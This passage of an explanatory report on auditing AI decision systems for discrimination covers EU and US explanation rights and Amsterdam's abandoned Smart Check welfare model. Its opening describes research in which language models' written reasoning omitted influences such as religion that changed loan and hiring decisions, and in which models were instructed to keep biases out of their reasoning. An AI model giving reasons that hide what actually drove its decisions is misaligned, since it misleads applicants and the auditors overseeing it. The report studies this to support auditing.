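The search covered seven models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, and used 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. In hiring, the unstated influences changed acceptance rates by about three to five percentage points. Across all three tasks, the effects ranged from about 1.5 to six points.

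A model's stated reasoning can leave out something that influenced its decision, as the loan application from the first section shows. Before the researchers added the sentence about religion, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected the applicant and called the ratio of debt to income an insurmountable concern. Afterwards it approved the loan and wrote that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. The model did not cite religion as a reason in either answer. When religion changed the decision, only 12.4% of responses cited it.

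Each of those answers would look reasonable by itself. The problem becomes visible when someone compares them, but a rejected applicant receives only one.

A model that mentions race more often in its reasoning does not necessarily make fairer decisions. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one attribute related to race in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, while GPT-4.1 mentioned it in 6%. In loan cases, Grok often wrote that such details were irrelevant. The search for unstated influences counts these disclaimers as mentions, so it can exclude an attribute that still affects decisions.

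To check their method, Arcuschin and colleagues told a model to apply particular biases and sometimes to keep them out of its reasoning. The method found 85% of the hidden biases and correctly excluded all the openly stated ones. The individual results on the seven models are less certain, because about a third of the effects had 95% confidence intervals that included zero. The overall pattern is more convincing, because in six of the models all 22 unstated gender effects favoured women and all 21 effects of race or ethnicity favoured minority applicants.

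Training a model to reason at length did not seem to reduce unstated influences. On the loan task, the reasoning model QwQ-32B had as many as a related model without that training. All seven models date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

The reasons a model writes for its decision can reveal discrimination, but the absence of any mention of it is weak evidence that none occurred. An auditor learns more by changing details in a person's file and comparing the model's decisions.

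### Associations inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's parameters can look for bias that doesn't show in its decisions or written reasons. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, from August 2026, measured how strongly three small open models associated a user with expertise. As in activation editing, the researchers found a direction in the models' activations. They did this by comparing sentences typical of an expert, such as one about having studied a topic for years, with sentences typical of a beginner. A new prompt's position along that direction gave an expertise score.

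They then asked questions from 20 occupations, adding a sentence about the user's gender, race, income, age or education, and measured behaviour by the reading level of the answers. Expertise scores varied more between groups than reading levels did. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, expertise scores were higher for White and Black users than for Hispanic and Asian users. Reading levels hardly changed with race or gender but did change with income.

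The researchers conclude that behavioural tests underestimate the associations inside these models. Their evidence for race and gender is weaker than this suggests, because they report no significant differences for either in the note to their main results. Stating the user's occupation reduced the differences in two of the models but often increased them in the third.

In a hiring test with 111 CVs, Gemma-2-2B normally accepted 49.6% of candidates. When the researchers pushed its activations along the expertise direction, this rose to 74.6%, and when they pushed the opposite way, it fell to 24.8%. But in Llama-3-8B, rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones. A direction that changes decisions when researchers push along it can therefore be a poor explanation of the decisions a model makes by itself.

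An association found inside a model would not normally prove discrimination, because the laws described earlier concern how an organisation treats people and the effects of that treatment. But an auditor can use it to decide which groups and prompts to test more thoroughly.

### Legal duties to explain a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has the most developed duty to explain decisions. Under the provisions listed in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), people significantly affected by a decision that software makes alone are entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Where the law permits such a decision, they can usually ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. According to Arthur Cox's *How Much Information Needs to Be Provided to Data Subjects*, the Court of Justice held in 2023 that a credit score itself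 counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

The Court of Justice of the European Union gave the leading ruling on what the explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because her credit was insufficient according to an automated assessment. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, told her only that it had given certain data about her equal weight. The information she received even suggested that her credit was very good.

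The court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. A detailed account of every step would not be enough either. Telling her how much different personal data would have changed the result might be enough.

Such an explanation could reveal some kinds of discrimination. If the company told a customer that she would have passed if she had lived at another address, she might suspect that the address stood in for ethnicity. But a company can usually describe many changes that would have reversed a decision, and it has little reason to choose an embarrassing one. The customer also would not learn how the company scored other people.

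An expert in the Austrian case had proposed giving the customer a list of other people's scores from the six months before and after her own, so she could check the company's explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union did not grant her direct access to protected data about others. If a company objects that an explanation would disclose such data or a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. Austria's general exemption for trade secrets was therefore incompatible with EU law.

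Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions by people who rely on a model's output. Someone adversely affected by a decision based on a high-risk system, such as one for hiring or credit, can ask the organisation that used it for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) ranks SHAP among the best methods for meeting this duty, but a method that fits the legal wording can still have the ambiguity described above.

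Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, and the final text of the amending law does not postpone it (Council of the European Union, 2026). But the postponement to December 2027 described earlier also covers the rules on which systems count as high-risk, so it is doubtful whether a rejected applicant can rely on the right before then. For systems already on the market by that date, the Act will generally apply only once their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

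American lenders must send an adverse action notice when they refuse credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants to the specific reasons, and Regulation B requires lenders to give the principal ones. The lender may name a factor, such as length of residence, without explaining how it counted against the applicant. According to FedFin's *AI Adverse-Action Requirements*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that lenders must send these notices even when another company supplies the model.

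In May 2025 the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents, including its 2022 circular on notices for decisions based on complex algorithms (PYMNTS, *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*). NCLC's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) notes that the withdrawal did not question the content of the guidance. The withdrawal also left the statute unchanged. None of the three changes to Regulation B described in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) concerns the notices.

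A notice can reveal a suspicious feature. If Earnest had told applicants that it refused them because of their college's default rate, some might have asked which colleges that rule affected. More often the reason will be ordinary, such as low income, and the applicant can't know whether the lender approved others with the same income. If the lender uses Shapley values to choose the principal reasons, the reasons listed may depend on how it treats correlated features. Rejected job applicants have no general federal right to reasons.

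### What access auditors need

An explanation usually covers one decision, but discrimination normally shows up when decisions are compared. The access an auditor needs depends on the comparison they want to make.

| Question | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Does the decision change with a protected attribute? | Permission to submit paired files to the system as the organisation uses it |
| Does the system select groups at different rates? | Decisions about real applicants, by position, with their group membership |
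| Does it make more mistakes about one group? | The same records, plus reliable outcomes |
| How does it use each feature? | The curves of a readable model, or permission to run an unreadable one many times |
| Could another model do as well with a smaller gap? | The training data, or the trained model and a representative sample |
| Does a language model hold hidden associations? | The model's parameters and activations |

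For a language model, letting auditors submit paired files is probably the most useful first step. It requires neither trade secrets nor real applicants' data. But tests by Karvonen and Marks showed that auditors need the employer's actual prompt and acceptance rate. Auditors also need records of real decisions to find harmful proxies that stay the same in both files.

Regulators can obtain much of this information. GDPR authorities may demand all the information they need from a company, according to the Dun & Bradstreet ruling. Under the amended AI Act, public bodies that enforce discrimination law can get the documents the Act requires, through the authority that supervises the system. Organisations that use AI can now process sensitive data to look for bias themselves, because the extension the Commission proposed in 2025 has become law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The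 AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

The European Commission's AI Office has the strongest powers. It can inspect premises, copy records, and order a company to explain an AI system and provide access to it. These powers cover systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, as well as those in very large online platforms. A national authority would normally oversee a recruitment product that one company builds on another's language model. Several member states had not yet appointed their authorities when the Future of Privacy Forum reviewed progress in 2026.

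## Testing a corrected model on live cases

A corrected model can pass tests on past records and still fail on new applicants. The best-documented example is Smart Check, a model Amsterdam built to select welfare applications for investigation. The city corrected it for bias, tried it on real applicants in 2023 and then abandoned it. Amsterdam gave the code and documentation to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom. Privacy law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so it ran the reporters' tests itself and returned totals for each group, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results, so small differences in the figures below mean little.

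### How Smart Check worked

In Amsterdam, a caseworker checks each welfare application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to a city adviser's figures in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing a model to take over the first check. It wanted fewer investigations, a larger share of them justified, and less bias than its caseworkers showed. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the model's main purpose was to keep people out of debt, because anyone who receives too much has to repay the excess.

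Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, the readable type of model described in the previous section. Its 15 features included the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, and avoided likely proxies such as postcodes. The model flagged anyone who scored above 0.56.

The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations. Officials had labelled more than half of these cases "investigation worthy", but caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. The city acknowledged that the label was open to subjective interpretation.

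The city also measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which agencies rarely do before they introduce a model. Caseworkers wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than other applicants, and women more often than men.

### Different verdicts on the first model

Lighthouse Reports published the first four rates below for the original model. The last two follow from them.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
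|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Mistakes among flagged people | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False negative rate | 55.6% | 40.8% |
| Base rate | 47% | 60% |

The model flagged far more non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones. Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, it flagged non-Dutch applicants at 1.7 times the rate of Dutch applicants. But its flags were wrong more often for Dutch applicants, so someone who looked only at precision could have concluded that the model was biased against Dutch people.

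Amsterdam chose the criterion in the second row because wrongful investigations cause the harm, and it wanted each group to bear an equal share of them. It rejected the criterion in the fourth row as too focused on the model's efficiency.

The city's criterion has a weakness: it divides the number of wrongly flagged applicants by everyone in the group, including people who did warrant investigation. Suppose a correction brought this figure to 15% for both groups. Only 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the others had nothing to investigate, so the false positive rates would be 28% and 37%. Among applicants with nothing to investigate, those who weren't Dutch would still be more likely to be flagged.

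### The correction and its side effects

In May 2022 the city's analysts ran the first model on applications from the previous year. Officials re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

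The developers then reweighted the training data by nationality, as in the earlier example of groups A and B, so that cases worth investigating counted for less if the person had a non-Western nationality.

The correction worked on the test data, where the model now wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, described the model as treating groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics.

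The city had not checked the model for bias related to parenthood. Lighthouse Reports found that the original model already had a higher false positive rate for full-time parents than for other applicants, and that reweighting widened the gap. Reweighting also widened the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flagged people who were flagged wrongly.

### Whether reducing one gap must widen another

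The impossibility results rule out closing every gap at once, but they allow several gaps to shrink together. The mathematics therefore does not support Lighthouse Reports' claim that, when base rates differ, reducing the gap in false positive rates will "invariably" increase the gap in precision, in the share flagged, or in both.

The reporters' own figures provide a counterexample. Suppose the city cancelled a third of the flags on non-Dutch applicants at random. The gaps below are in percentage points.

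| Gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants | Original model | After cancelling a third of non-Dutch flags |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 18.5 | 0.8 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 3.4 |
| False negative rate | 14.8 | 4.9 |
| Mistakes among flagged people | 6.3 | 6.3 |

Four gaps shrink and the fifth stays the same, because randomly cancelling flags removes the same proportion of correct and mistaken ones. No city should adopt this rule, since it treats people differently by nationality and discards a third of the justified flags in one group. But it shows that narrowing a gap can mean missing more cases rather than widening another gap. Better predictions could narrow the gap without missing more cases.

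This particular reweighting caused the harm to parents, which was not mathematically inevitable either. If the developers had measured both gaps, they could have looked for weights that kept both small.

### The 2023 pilot

From April to August 2023, the city ran Smart Check on incoming applications. It scored 1,582 of them and flagged 408 (26%), according to Çapkurt (2025), in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG*. Caseworkers had earlier flagged 7%, but that figure covers welfare recipients in general, not only new applicants.

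The gaps had reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. In late November Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project, and the city council later agreed.

Accounts of the model's performance conflict. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations increased and that a flag was hardly more likely to be justified than under the old process. The city's final evaluation, as summarised by its research platform openresearch.amsterdam, concluded that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. The two accounts may differ because they counted cases at different stages. Staff went through a checklist for each flagged application before deciding whether to pass it to an investigator, so flags could rise more than full investigations.

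The pilot can't show whom caseworkers would have flagged without the model, because it had no independent comparison. In the Pulitzer Center's account, a person reviewed the same applications as the model, while Lighthouse Reports describes the model as having fully replaced the old process. These descriptions could both be partly right. According to the Algorithm Register, staff did check the flagged applications, but only after the model had selected them.

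### Why the gaps may have reversed

The high number of flags has a fairly simple explanation. Suppose half of the training cases but only 7% of live applications warranted investigation, and nothing else differed. A score then has to be converted from the training odds to the live odds:

live odds = 0.56/0.44 × 0.07/0.93 ÷ (0.5/0.5) = 0.096.

A score of 0.56 would mean a real probability of about 9%. The city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94 to flag only people with a probability of at least 56%. The true shift was probably smaller, because 7% is the share of applications that caseworkers flagged, not the share with something wrong. Still, Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was too low, and the city could easily have raised it.

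Neither a low threshold nor a general fall in base rates explains why the gap changed direction. The corrected model imagined above has false positive rates of 28% for Dutch applicants and 37% for others. If only 7% of each group warranted investigation and those rates stayed the same, the model would wrongly flag 26% of Dutch applicants and 35% of the rest. The gap would reopen against non-Dutch applicants, the opposite of what happened.

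The population may also have changed in other ways, since the training data covered only people whom officials had already chosen to investigate, while the pilot covered new applicants generally. If a feature such as having several registered addresses was a warning sign among people already under investigation but common among ordinary Dutch applicants, the model would wrongly flag more of those applicants. Comparing the features of the two populations would help test this.

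The labels are another possible cause. A flag counted as wrong if officials decided that the case did not warrant investigation. If they were more willing to uphold flags on non-Dutch applicants, the recorded mistakes would fall more heavily on Dutch applicants, even if the actual mistakes did not. This would also fit the earlier finding about caseworkers. It cannot be the whole explanation, because officials also judged the first model's flags, and its recorded mistakes fell more heavily on non-Dutch applicants.

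Chance could account for some of the reversal. Suppose half of the 1,582 applicants were women and half of the 408 flags were mistaken. A 22% difference would then mean that the model wrongly flagged about 14.2% of women and 11.6% of men. The z-test described earlier gives 1.5, below the usual cut-off of 1.96, so the gap between the sexes could easily be due to chance. Lighthouse Reports describes the gap by nationality as substantial, so chance is a less convincing explanation for that gap.

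The reweighting may also have been tuned too closely to the test data, a risk described earlier with the Boston mortgage models. Several of these causes could have acted together, and the pilot was not designed to separate them.

### What officials do with a score

The gap that applicants experience also depends on how staff respond to a flag. Until 2020, for example, the Dutch tax authority's benefits office used a model to pick out risky claims for childcare and rent support. The officials who checked those claims knew the model had rated them as risky but not why. Çapkurt recounts that some officials told the accounting firm PwC they may have searched extra carefully for evidence to confirm a high score. The model disproportionately selected people without Dutch nationality, single parents and families on low incomes, so the extra scrutiny fell mostly on them.

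An invented example shows how this can create a difference in the records. Two groups have 1,000 applicants each, and 100 applications in each group contain a mistake. A model flags 40% of one group and 20% of the other, but within each group it picks out mistakes no better than chance. Officials find 80% of the mistakes in flagged files and 30% of those in the rest.

| | First group | Second group |
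|---|---|---|
| Mistakes found in flagged files | 32 of 40 | 16 of 20 |
| Mistakes found in other files | 18 of 60 | 24 of 80 |
| Recorded rate for the group | 5% | 4% |

The groups are equally careful, but the records now suggest otherwise, and a model retrained on them would learn the difference.

Scores can also be reused for other purposes. The benefits office passed 561 suspicious addresses to joint enforcement projects, and for 56 of them the risk score was the only reason for doing so.

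To guard against this, Amsterdam trained its staff and gave them a checklist of six questions, including whether the three most important data points clearly indicated a problem. These precautions gave staff a reason to disagree with the model, but they still knew it had flagged the file. Britain's DWP goes further by not telling staff which benefit requests its model flagged. Neither precaution guarantees that staff will correct a biased selection. In the American health care study by Obermeyer and colleagues, doctors who could override the algorithm corrected little of its bias.

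### Running a trial that can give an answer

Amsterdam did more testing than most public bodies, and its experience suggests how to design a better trial:

1. Score live applications without acting on the scores. Have staff examine the flagged files together with a random sample of the others, without telling them which are which.
2. If that goes well, assign new applications at random to the model or to caseworkers, so that both work on the same kind of applicants in the same months.
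3. Before the trial, decide which groups to compare, by which criterion, and how large a gap is acceptable.
4. Track the gaps, the number of flags and the share of flags that prove justified.
5. Write down in advance which results will end the trial.

The city's 2022 test met part of the first condition, because nobody faced consequences. But officials re-examined only the applications that the model had flagged, so the test could not show whom the model had missed. *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (Weerts, 2026), a study for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, recommends comparing a model's precision with that of a random sample. If checks on the cases a model selects find no more violations than the same number of random checks, the model has no advantage that could justify a gap. El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues (2023), who advised on a similar model in Rotterdam, consider random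 checks desirable once a model is running, because they break the feedback loop in which the model learns only from cases that it selected.

The gap a city is willing to accept also determines how long the trial must last, because smaller gaps take more people to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting that 12% of one group and 15% of another are wrongly flagged, a city needs about 2,000 people in each group. Amsterdam's pilot had fewer than 1,600 people in total.

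The limit on acceptable bias should be above zero. Groot Wassink ended the project because the city could not rule out bias "with certainty", and Çapkurt objects that no one ever can. A city could, for example, set the limit at three percentage points. It would stop if the whole 95% confidence interval for the gap lay above the limit, and pass the model if the whole interval lay below it. On the assumptions used above, the pilot's gap between women and men was 2.6 points, with an interval from −0.7 to 5.9. Because that interval includes three points, the model would neither have passed nor failed, and the city would have needed more applications. The rule should specify how many more, and what happens if the result is still unclear.

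The more often a city checks a model, the stricter each test needs to be. If the city tests the accumulating results five times at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. A serious gap may still justify suspending the model before the evidence is conclusive, because any harm from waiting falls on the applicants.

Dutch law sets no numerical limit, so judges weigh each case. The 14 data professionals Weerts interviewed found this weighing one of their greatest difficulties, and several thought developers should not have to do it. Members of Amsterdam's city council learned about Smart Check only in the month the pilot was due to start, years after development began.

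### Whether the city should have used such a model at all

On one view, the experiment succeeded because the city found that its model was not good enough and dropped it before it affected many more people. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted to spend perhaps another 12 months refining the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that stopping also meant choosing the old process, which had its own biases. Jiahao Chen, an ethics consultant quoted by the Pulitzer Center, asks why AI systems should meet a higher standard than people.

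That comparison is fair only if the city also examines its caseworkers. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 it had repeatedly postponed it. A draft letter from 2024, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie*, describes optional training on prejudice and a check of each decision by a second official. These steps may help, but the letter includes no new measurement of the gaps the city had already found.

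The other view is that better testing could not have saved the project. In March 2022, before any pilot, Amsterdam's Participation Council, which included benefit recipients and their advocates, asked the city to stop the project. It argued that processing everyone's data was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. By that estimate, about 47 of the 1,582 applications in the pilot were fraudulent. Even if the model had caught all of them, more than 350 of the applications it flagged would not have been fraudulent. Some of those applicants had made honest mistakes that could have left them in debt, which the city regarded as a good reason to check. But the city could have looked for such mistakes by asking applicants to correct their forms, without giving anyone a risk score.

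Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought the model carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown it needed the model enough to justify that risk. He warned that correcting a gap by nationality could still leave a gap affecting migrant women, or migrant women in certain districts, and that such gaps would be hard to detect.

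The legal test for indirect discrimination, described earlier, covers these objections. Amsterdam would have had trouble showing that Smart Check served its aim, given the conflicting evidence on whether it outperformed caseworkers. The Participation Council's objection is about whether the checks were necessary and proportionate. On necessity, Weerts notes that a less harmful alternative can be reasonable even if it is slightly more expensive or less effective. A smaller gap would lighten the burden on applicants but would not show that the checks were needed. A city can examine both necessity and proportionality before it builds anything, and Amsterdam estimates that it spent about €535,000 on Smart Check.

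Surveys suggest that the council's distrust is common among people who depend on benefits. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain, who chose between a slower human decision and a faster AI decision with more wrongful refusals. Benefit recipients rejected the AI more often than other people, and a right of appeal to a human increased trust only slightly. People who did not receive benefits overestimated how far recipients would trust the AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in a study of 777 Americans preferred human decisions in three of four scenarios, which covered insurance, hiring, prison sentences and mortgages. Both studies asked about AI making or shaping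 the decision, whereas Smart Check only chose whom to examine, so opposition to it might have been milder.

De Zwart suggested that Amsterdam could instead build a model to find residents who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Someone flagged by mistake would then usually receive, at most, an unnecessary letter. The city would still have to check whether the model missed some groups, and would need to process data about people who had never asked it for help.
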